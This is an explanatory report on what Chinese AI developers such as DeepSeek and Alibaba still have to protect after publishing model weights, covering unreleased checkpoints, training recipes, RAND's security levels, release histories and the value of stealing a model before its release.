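# How publishing model weights changes what Chinese AI developers must protect

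## What does a developer give away when it publishes a model's weights?

Several of China's leading AI companies let anyone download their models. The best known are DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, and the Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Baidu, which kept its models to itself for years, has also begun to publish some of its flagships, meaning its most capable models at a given time. The downloaded files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Most writing on AI security treats those files as a thief's main target, so a company that publishes them may at first seem to have nothing left to steal.

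A developer that publishes a model's weights still has a good deal to protect. How much depends on what the release contains and whether releases continue. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both changed what they publish over time. Stanford HAI sees no guarantee that Beijing's support for open models will last, and a draft export rule of October 2026 would cover both weights and training methods.

### Weights, checkpoints and recipes

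A language model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its designers choose the structure of the calculation, called the architecture, and training sets the numbers. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The final numbers are the weights. Anyone who has the weights, knows the architecture and has enough hardware can run the model.

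Training a model costs far more than running it, which is why its weights attract thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are dated, but anyone who copies the weights still avoids nearly all the cost of making them.

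Long training runs can crash, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. They save more checkpoints later, as they train the model further to follow instructions or reason step by step. The published file is one of many checkpoints, and the developer may hold others that are newer, larger or otherwise different.

The training recipe consists of the methods, settings, code and order of steps that turn data and computing power into weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 report, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for a slightly wider category that also includes techniques for running a finished model efficiently. The recipe is spread across code, internal documentation and the memories of the people who worked on it. Some parts run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others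 fit into a few sentences that someone could overhear.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open-source"

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options. At one end, the developer keeps the model entirely private. Next are hosted models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. People can use them only through the developer's app or its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Further along are open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data or training code. A few developers release the data and code too, with or without restrictions on use. Newspapers tend to call all downloadable models open source.

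The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is the reference point for the stricter term. It requires a developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system (including settings), and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share the data itself, a full description is enough. The definition also suggests that a release might include, for example, checkpoints from key intermediate stages of training and the final "optimizer state", the values that the training software keeps alongside the weights and that help an engineer resume a run.

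Someone with an open-weight model can run it, study it, retrain it for a new purpose and strip out its safeguards, but the weights alone are not enough to recreate it from scratch. The differences between the two definitions show roughly what an open-weight developer still keeps to itself.

### What publication ends

Security engineers have three separate aims. Confidentiality means nobody reads or copies something without permission. Integrity means nobody has secretly altered it. Availability means the people who rely on it can access it when they need it.

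A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the confidentiality of that one file. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down, but they cannot recall copies people have already saved or posted elsewhere, as Bengio and colleagues point out. RAND's 2024 report concludes that after a public release there is "no longer value in securing specific copies". This seems plainly right about copying. The report covers only theft, copying and imitation of weights, and expressly leaves out integrity and availability.

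The integrity of a model's weights arguably matters more after a release than before it. A developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once by repairing it on its own servers. But everyone who builds a product on a downloadable model inherits its flaws, and the developer can't make them update. Anyone who tampered with the file before release would reach all of those people.

Once enough copies of the released model are in circulation, hardly anyone, including its developer, could make it unavailable to the public. But the developer's app, API and training computers are as easy to disrupt as before.

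The table goes through a developer's assets one at a time.

| Asset | What it consists of | Effect of publishing the weights | What remains to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The checkpoint that the developer chose to publish | Discloses it fully | Integrity: users need the file that the developer meant to release |
| Unreleased checkpoints | Models still in training, earlier versions, models for internal use | Leaves them secret | Confidentiality and integrity |
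| Training recipe | Methods, settings, code, order of steps, lessons from failed runs | Partly discloses it: outsiders can see the architecture and infer some methods | Confidentiality of the rest; integrity of the code |
| Training data | Text and other material, and the choices made in selecting and cleaning it | Leaves it mostly secret, apart from fragments that a model may reproduce | Confidentiality; integrity, since altered data can alter a model |
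| User data | Prompts, uploaded files and account records from the hosted service | Leaves it secret, unless the developer trained the model on it | Confidentiality above all |
| Computing arrangements | Which chips, how many, where, from whom, and the software that links them | Leaves them secret: file size shows roughly what running the model takes, not what training took | Confidentiality and availability |
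| Release channel | Accounts, passwords and signing keys behind the download page | Partly discloses it: the address is public, the credentials are not | Integrity |

The recipe is the hardest item to assess. A usable release includes the model's architecture, because people can't run the model without it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that access to weights can also expose some of the innovations behind them. But they also describe training tricks that leave no obvious trace for an outsider to find, and failed experiments presumably leave even less.

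DeepSeek's V3 model gives some idea of how much work can lie outside the weights file. The company reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run, and said that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The final run was therefore only part of the effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the figure with an outside estimate of well over $500 million for DeepSeek's total spending on hardware. The ratio between the two is not a useful measure of hidden knowledge, because the hardware serves many purposes besides that single run.

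Training data is less secret than it may seem. Developers often scrape it from public sites or buy it from commercial suppliers, RAND notes. Rivals can therefore get much of the same raw material. They cannot as easily learn how a developer filtered and mixed the data, but that knowledge belongs with the recipe.

User data differs from everything else in the table because a developer collects it by also running a hosted service, and would have to guard it whether or not it published its weights. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines need not send the developer anything.

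Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare stealing weights with stealing know-how. Stolen weights are a working product immediately, while know-how is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But know-how can improve every model that the thief builds afterwards. They judge some insights to be strategically more valuable than any single model, though some give an advantage for only a few weeks. By that reasoning, a developer that publishes its weights gives away a working product but keeps much of what it needs to build the next one. Other well-equipped laboratories would be best placed to exploit a theft of that know-how.

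### Who might attack

Criminals want money, so their obvious targets are account records and systems they can hold for ransom. Whether the company publishes its weights makes little difference to either.

Competitors have more use for unreleased models and the training recipe than for published weights. They can break into the developer's network or hire someone who already knows the recipe. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on another model's outputs and doesn't require a break-in. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model.

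Insiders, meaning employees and contractors who already have access, may well be the biggest threat to know-how. The experts at a 2025 workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on ranked human intelligence above every other kind of threat. They used the term to cover bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, skilful questioning and staff who talk too much at conferences.

Foreign states have more people and patience than any other attackers. For a developer in Hangzhou, they include the United States. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That figure is old, and it gives some idea of scale but no evidence about AI companies. States could sabotage models as well as steal from developers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list the poisoning of training data (planting material that makes a model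 misbehave) alongside the theft of trade secrets, and argue that no company can handle state attackers alone. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to AI laboratories, and they disclose that their advice could bring it business.

A developer's own government could also be a threat. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. RAND doesn't name any countries, but the warning matters for any developer in China.

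Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked permanently, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are consistent if a leak by someone who received a copy legitimately does not count as theft. The lack of confirmed public cases is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

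### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo sorted attackers into five classes by people, time and money, and matched each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5) so that defences could be compared. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The researchers also catalogued 38 ways to obtain weights and asked experts which class of attacker could carry out each one.

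| Level | Attack that it should withstand | Typical attackers | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
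| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Access only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
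| SL5 | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about the highest security level. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the attacks its level covers, but only that someone could plausibly claim this for a system at SL5, which in 2024 it considered not yet attainable. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026. The experts behind the original scale largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others that nothing would seriously hinder a top state. The upper levels are therefore better read as rough classes than as measurements.

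RAND's scale applies only to weights that somebody wants to keep secret, so none of its levels apply to the public R1 file. The scale does cover a checkpoint that a developer plans to publish next month, at least until the day of release. Some of the measures also protect against sabotage. Strict limits on who can access the weights and checks on outside software hinder saboteurs as much as thieves, while a cap on how fast data can leave the building mainly prevents copying.

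Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel set of security levels for know-how, using the same five classes of attacker. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, and they give the example of one that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. An open-weight developer might want the reverse, but it could do this only to a limited extent for models it has yet to release. In their scheme, protecting know-how first requires adequate protection for the underlying weights, because a thief with an unreleased checkpoint can work out part of the recipe from it.

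## How have DeepSeek and Alibaba changed what they publish?

Since late 2024 DeepSeek has published the weights of each of its main models, usually when it opened the hosted version. Alibaba has changed course several times. It ran its strongest models only on its own servers for most of 2025 and the first half of 2026, published the weights of one in August 2026, and three months later launched the next one without publishing its weights.

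The table lists the main releases in order. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that let anyone use, change and sell the material, with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice.

| Model | Hosted access | Weights and licence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | December 2024, DeepSeek's own licence |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | January 2025, MIT |
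| Qwen3 | April 2025 | April 2025, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | December 2025, MIT |
| Qwen3.5 (largest open version) | February 2026 | 16 February 2026, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Around 1 April 2026 | None |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Around 1 April 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | Between April and July 2026 | Together with the hosted preview |
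| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, Alibaba's own licence |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026, MIT |
| Qwen4-Max | 11 November 2026 (preview), 16 November (general) | None |

The months and licences for 2024 and 2025, and the licence for Qwen3.5, are the commonly reported ones. The other entries come from the developers' notices or press coverage at the time.

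### DeepSeek's steadier practice

DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September, making the model available through its API and linking to the weights and a technical report in the same notice. DeepSeek's download page lists the MIT licence. The company had handled the V4 preview the same way. Its licence terms have loosened slightly since V3, whose weights came with a list of forbidden uses.

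V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in a new family, but DeepSeek claims that it beats V4-Pro, its previous top model. If so, the best model DeepSeek had announced was also free to download. The company then began to withdraw V4-Pro from its own service. DeepSeek said in the English version of its notice that it would send every request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash from 14 September until a V4.1-Pro was ready. People who had downloaded the V4 weights could keep running them.

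Some users may have reached V4.1-Pro before its release. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a user-submitted story on a Chinese news portal, claimed on 8 November that DeepSeek had begun quietly testing the model on its live service. It cited a software developer who gave 50 private tasks to whatever model DeepSeek was then serving as V4-Pro. That model passed 32, compared with 24 for the August version. This evidence is weak because DeepSeek had already said it would answer V4-Pro requests with V4.1-Flash, which alone might explain the better score. But if the story is right, DeepSeek too has a period when a model is in use and its weights are still secret.

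### Alibaba's reversals

Alibaba calls its strongest models Max. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the Max line began in January 2025, and Alibaba offered it only through its API and chat app until August 2026. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) gives a later date for when Alibaba began withholding weights, calling Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, its first major model without open weights. The earlier date seems right for the Max line as a whole, but Qwen3-Max was more prominent. China Innovation Watch reported that it had more than a trillion parameters (individual weights) and ranked third on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers.

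Qwen's own dated list includes a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, published in February 2026, so Jordamøn's further claim that every later frontier model was available only through the API is too strong. Whether the February model counts as a flagship is debatable, because the team later called Qwen3.8 its first open release of a "Qwen-Max-class model", which puts the earlier model in a lower class.

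Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba launched three hosted-only models within three days. The first was an upgrade to its image generator, followed by Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media, and Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba built for longer tasks with software tools. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes", and it released two smaller Qwen3.6 models later in April. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was again hosted-only. Z.ai, another Chinese developer known for open models, made its GLM-5-Turbo hosted-only at about the same time as Alibaba's April launches.

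Alibaba reversed course in the summer. In July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Days later Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai. On 3 August it made the model available through its API and promised to release the weights the following week, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. According to Qwen's list, Alibaba released the weights on 12 August, as promised, and those of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 14 August.

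The model Alibaba sells differs slightly from the one it published. Qwen's download page describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as a version "with more features" based on the published weights. The hosted version accepts images, can answer without first reasoning at length, has built-in tools and takes a million tokens of input by default. The published version handles only text, always reasons first, and takes about 262,000 tokens unless the user extends it. Presumably, then, Alibaba still holds weights for handling images that nobody outside the company has, so even in its most open month there was still something in the Max model for a thief to copy.

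In November Alibaba returned to its usual practice for Max models and did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. It gave a limited preview of the model on the 11th and opened it to all developers on the 16th, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). It said that smaller Qwen4 models would follow as open releases. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed release with "earlier Qwen flagships", but only one earlier Max model had been open. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, so size is very unlikely to be why Alibaba withheld the weights.

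Safety may have played some part, though the commercial reasons for keeping a flagship closed were much older. *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, mentions stronger security measures in the new model, after incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models and hacking. According to Stan, these measures included removing training data that would have improved the model's attack skills and keeping data on finding and fixing flaws.

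### Free to download, but not always free to sell

Alibaba published two models in August under different licences. Qwen3.8-27B uses Apache 2.0, while the Max model uses Alibaba's own licence, which DeepLearning.AI compares to the MIT licence with extra conditions for large businesses. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A company that sells access to the model, or sells a work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. Businesses that use the model only internally are exempt, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

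The separate licence lets Alibaba ask for money. Shortly before the weights came out, two unnamed people who knew the company's plans told Reuters that Alibaba would seek a share of the revenue major users made from the model, but had not settled the rate (*Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, Deccan Chronicle). Moonshot had set the precedent with Kimi K3, whose licence requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year. One of the two people said Moonshot asked for up to 30 percent. In mid-August, Webster (2026) confirmed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Alibaba had followed Moonshot in seeking a share from outside hosting companies.

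Alibaba had used custom terms before. An older licence, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, required any business with more than 100 million monthly users to request permission, which would have applied to very few companies. The 2026 terms apply to much smaller companies and single out the hosting firms that compete with Alibaba's own cloud.

If a hosting company ignored the terms, Alibaba would have to sue to enforce them. But such a licence lets a developer publish its weights and still charge the businesses that profit most from them, so the need for revenue does not by itself force a developer to keep weights secret.

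Such deals may also create a new security problem. Paddy Srinivasan runs the American cloud company DigitalOcean, which has an agreement with Moonshot. He told Reuters that hosting firms pay partly for early access to the next version of a model. If early access means receiving the files, unreleased weights end up on other companies' servers, and the developer depends on those companies' security until it publishes the weights.

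### Why a developer would stop publishing

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, attributed the spring launches to a lack of money in its April 2026 article *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Chinese developers had far less investment than American ones. ChinaTalk estimated that investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. It argued that small open models could win customers abroad but would never pay for the largest computing clusters. It doubted that the Chinese state would spend the billions needed to keep open models going, and thought that even a spectacular open release of DeepSeek V4 would not change the other companies' finances.

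Alibaba has a further motive, because it sells cloud computing. Webster thinks business strategy is the most likely explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep the best Qwen3.6 model closed. Unlike the startups, Alibaba has the servers to run a popular model itself, and a customer who comes for the model may also buy other services. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba is aiming for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which would require growth of more than 40 percent a year. The models bring in only a small fraction of that amount directly. Alibaba Cloud reported that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected annual recurring revenue from model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter.

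Competition at home also pushes developers toward closed models. *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, a commentary by the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, describes a race among Chinese developers to cut prices and presents closed models as one way out of it. When several companies can host the same downloadable model, each can undercut the others, including the developer that paid for the training. Zhipu and MiniMax have also listed on the stock market and now have shareholders to satisfy.

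### Why it would carry on

Thorbecke nevertheless argued, in the same month as ChinaTalk, that Chinese developers were unlikely to give up open models altogether. She expected them to mix open and closed releases, because giving up open ones could do them more harm than good.

The largest benefit is adoption. eWeek reported in August that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models and over 300,000 derivative models. The number of users must be far smaller, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but Thorbecke also puts Qwen's share of the world's open-model downloads at more than half. She cites a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an American investment firm, who estimates that about 80 percent of startups that pitch to the firm and use open models use Chinese ones.

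Adoption can bring in money indirectly. Jordamøn summarises Wu's argument that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for heavier work, which Alibaba would like to supply. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, similarly told Zhang that a closed model is a product, while an open one creates an ecosystem of other people's products. This argument is strongest for a company with something else to sell, and it applies about equally to small open models and an open flagship. That may be why Alibaba has kept publishing small models regardless of what it did with Max.

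For a startup, reputation probably matters more. Webster observes that the attention DeepSeek won with R1 showed other Chinese startups how an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Official approval also helps, though it may not last.

The shortage of chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to let other companies host their models. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a developer needs the same chips to serve its users and to train its next model. If other companies host the model, the developer can keep more of its chips for training. DeepSeek seems to be severely short of them. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model*, another Bloomberg report, describes an outage of about five hours in October 2026, which some experts blamed on too little computing power. In its notice for V4.1-Flash,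 DeepSeek invites organisations that have about 2,000 graphics processors and want to run the model on a large scale to get in touch.

These motives partly explain why the two companies behave so differently. DeepSeek struggles to serve its existing users and loses little when someone else hosts its model. Alibaba has server capacity to sell, and an outside host running Qwen may take customers from its cloud business.

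By August ChinaTalk's forecast looked wrong. DeepSeek had published V4, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 and Alibaba had opened a Max model for the first time. ChinaTalk's diagnosis that the developers lacked money held up better, since Moonshot and Alibaba both wrote their licences to bring in revenue. In November Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Thorbecke's forecast of a mixture of open and closed models fits the whole record best, although a forecast that broad would fit most outcomes.

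### How often the flagship changed, and with how much notice

The number of times Alibaba has switched its flagship between open and closed depends on which models count as flagships. The Max line has switched twice, to open in August 2026 and back to closed in November. If the flagship is the best Qwen model at the time, whatever its name, Alibaba switched three times in the 19 months after it released the open Qwen3 in April 2025, or five times if the Qwen3.5 model of February 2026 also counts. DeepSeek's main models have not changed status since V3.

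The public had nine days' firm notice that the Qwen3.8-Max weights were coming. Alibaba appears to have given no comparable warning before it withheld a model's weights. Users found out when a model launched without a download link, and even then they sometimes could not tell whether the weights would come later. Alibaba published the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video model WAN, but launched WAN 2.5 through the API only. More than 100 developers backed a public request asking whether the WAN 2.5 weights would follow. Jordamøn found that they had not appeared as of April 2026.

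Alibaba's security staff presumably hear of such decisions before the public, though perhaps not long before. About a week before Alibaba published the Qwen3.8-Max weights, it was still discussing what share of revenue to ask for, according to Reuters.

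## Why would anyone steal a model that will soon be free?

The value of stealing a model before its release depends on which version the thief takes and on the exposure window, the time between when the model becomes worth stealing and when its developer publishes the weights. A thief gains little by stealing a model a week before publication, but four months of early access may cover most of the model's useful life. Developers also never publish some of the versions they make during development.

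### The copies behind one published model

DeepSeek described R1's training in enough detail to trace the model's main versions. It began with V3-Base, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to answer people. It then relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names five later versions and gives test scores for each. The tests include AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

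| Version | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.6% | Not given | Yes |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 24.7% | Yes |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | Apparently not |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% | Apparently not |
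| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1% | 62.1% | Apparently not |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 87.6% | Yes |

The table leaves out many short-lived copies. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, and every 400 steps DeepSeek made the latest version the new reference for measuring how far the model had drifted. That makes about 26 copies, plus any that engineers saved in case of a crash.

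Shortly before R1's release, Dev3 would have been well worth stealing because it was almost as good at mathematics as the finished R1. Now that anyone can download R1, hardly anybody would want Dev3.

Some of these copies had little or no refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and for following a format. For R1 itself, it added rewards for harmlessness in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A checkpoint saved just before then would have had most of R1's reasoning ability but would not have been trained with those rewards, though general examples earlier in training may have taught it to refuse some requests.

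Losing an earlier checkpoint that lacks safeguards could be serious for a hosted model. Gekker and colleagues note that many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief with an earlier version would never face them. The loss matters less for an open-weight model because anyone can strip the safeguards from the published version, so the thief would mostly benefit by getting the model sooner.

DeepSeek's later models involve more copies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes separate specialist models for six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tasks with software tools, coding with tools, and search. DeepSeek trained them all from the same base checkpoint and used them to produce the training examples for the final model. It does not seem to have published the specialists. It did publish V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version trained only on reasoning, which reached gold-medal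 level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

A stolen V3.2 specialist would probably lose most of its value once DeepSeek released the final model. DeepSeek found that models trained on the specialists' examples scored only slightly below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek made these measurements itself, but it would have had little reason to merge the specialists if the result were much worse.

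DeepSeek combined its specialists differently for V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The final model, or student, writes its own answers. At each word, the specialists act as teachers by supplying the probabilities they would have given to the possible next words, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to theirs. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how DeepSeek loads the teachers' weights on demand during this process. DeepSeek therefore can't move those weights to offline storage until the student is finished, because the training computers need access to them.

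Developers sometimes use a model they have not yet released to train another. DeepSeek disclosed in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 partly on reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". It published V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so some version of R1 was good enough to help train another model at least 25 days before the public could download R1.

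Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models in three stages, then put the largest ones through four stages of further training. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how quickly a checkpoint can improve. The flagship's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in only 170 steps of reinforcement learning. Alibaba then used its flagships to teach the smaller models, which took about a tenth of the computing time of the full four stages. In this case the teachers were public too, since Alibaba released the whole Qwen3 family.

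Alibaba appears to have left the base versions of its 235-billion-parameter flagship and its 32-billion-parameter model out of that release, although it reported scores for both and published base versions of the other models. It also reported scores for the base version of Qwen2.5-Plus, an older 271-billion-parameter model that it offered only as a hosted service. A competing laboratory with its own methods of further training might want these base models more than the finished ones, because a base model is usually a better starting point for that training.

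Developers outside China also use unpublished models as teachers. Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that it used two internal versions of its Medium 3 model to test how best to train Ministral 3, a family of small models. During pretraining, Mistral Small 3.1 gave better results as a teacher than the larger, more capable Medium 3, although the small models benefited from the stronger Medium 3.1 later in training. So the most capable unreleased model isn't necessarily the most useful one to steal.

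The last copy before publication is the release candidate, which the developer has chosen and is testing and packaging. It is the easiest copy to use, and it will stay secret for the shortest time.

### What the thief gets

The most obvious gain is a head start. Gekker and colleagues warn that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, which may be true of weights the owner would otherwise keep secret. If the owner is going to release the weights, the thief's head start lasts at most until publication.

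How much that time is worth depends on the thief. DeepSeek estimates that V4's reasoning trails the best closed models by about three to six months. A leading American laboratory already has something better, so it would gain little from running V4 early, though it might want to study how DeepSeek built it. Another Chinese developer would gain more, as would a criminal group or state agency that can't use the best American models. All of them would need a lot of hardware to run a large stolen model. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters for each token, according to Zhang, but the hardware has to store all 2.4 trillion.

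An early copy would also let a competitor measure the model's strengths before release and then bring forward its own launch, cut its prices or concentrate on something else. A few days' access may be enough. The competitor could learn even more from a set of specialist checkpoints, because they would show which fields the developer had invested in. Investors might pay for the same information, since Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are public companies and the release of R1 shook markets around the world.

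The thief may also get a model that the developer never releases. Most specialist models, the larger Qwen3 base models and, so far, Qwen4-Max are in this group. A developer can't always tell in advance which models will be. Chinese officials have talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to three unnamed people cited in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If such limits stopped a planned release, a checkpoint that had already been stolen would become much more valuable.

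One of the three people also said that officials had talked about making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The talks covered open models as well as closed ones, so at least some officials don't seem to see giving models away as a reason to worry less about theft.

### How much is an early copy worth?

As an invented example, suppose a model stays competitive for 180 days after it is finished, and each day of use is worth the same. A thief copies it on the day it is finished, and the developer publishes it *d* days later. The thief then has the model before everyone else for *d* / 180 of its useful life. That share is 7 / 180, or about 4 percent, if the theft happens one week before publication, and 120 / 180, or about 67 percent, if it happens 120 days before.

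We can apply the same invented lifetime to real releases. The day counts in the table are minimums, because each model must have existed for some time before the first public sign of it.

| Model | Known part of the exposure window | Days | Share of a 180-day life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | From the opening of the API to publication | 9 | 5% |
| R1 series | From the release of V3, which it had taught, to the release of R1 | 25 | 14% |
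| DeepSeek V4 | From the first report of access for chipmakers to the preview | At least 35 | At least 19% |
| Qwen4-Max | From the limited preview onwards | No end announced | All of it, unless Alibaba publishes |

The early days of using a stolen model are probably worth more than the later ones, because few competing models are as good yet. Assuming that every day is worth the same is therefore convenient but often inaccurate. If the value of a day's use instead falls steadily from its full level on the first day to zero on day 180, the first week accounts for nearly 8 percent of the total value and the first 120 days for 89 percent.

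A stolen model's value would probably fall in jumps, each time a competitor published a better one. That could happen the day after the theft or not for months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, any unreleased Chinese model that was slightly worse immediately lost much of its value.

A thief also needs time to get the model running. If that takes 14 days, a copy stolen a week before publication gives no head start, and the share for a copy stolen 120 days before falls from 67 to 59 percent. The delay is longer for large models if the thief lacks a suitable cluster. It matters less to a thief who only wants to see what a competitor is doing.

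The calculation also depends on the thief getting a finished model. Four months before publication, the best available checkpoint may still be a base model or a partly trained specialist model. A laboratory with its own engineers could finish training it, but most criminals could not. The risk of theft by criminals may therefore be greatest during a fairly short period, between when the model starts working well and when it is published.

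None of these curves fits a model that stays secret. Such a model still loses value as competitors improve, but the thief doesn't lose the advantage to a public release.

### Partners with early copies

A model's weights may leave the developer's network before release. Chipmakers want their software ready for the new model, cloud companies want to offer it on release day, and large customers want to try it. Each company that receives the weights adds at least one more place where they could be stolen.

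Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 2 percent chance of losing a model before release. If it gives copies to ten partners that are just as careful, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the eleven loses it is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20 percent. The real risks aren't independent, since one software flaw could affect several firms at once. Some partners will also be less careful than the developer.

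According to Zhang, sixteen "chipmakers and developer communities" announced support for MiniMax's H3, a model that generates video, on 3 August 2026, the day MiniMax published it. They included Huawei's Ascend chip business, Moore Threads, AMD and Intel. Same-day support suggests some preparation, but Zhang doesn't report that any of them had the weights in advance. They could have prepared using technical documents, test code or access to a hosted version.

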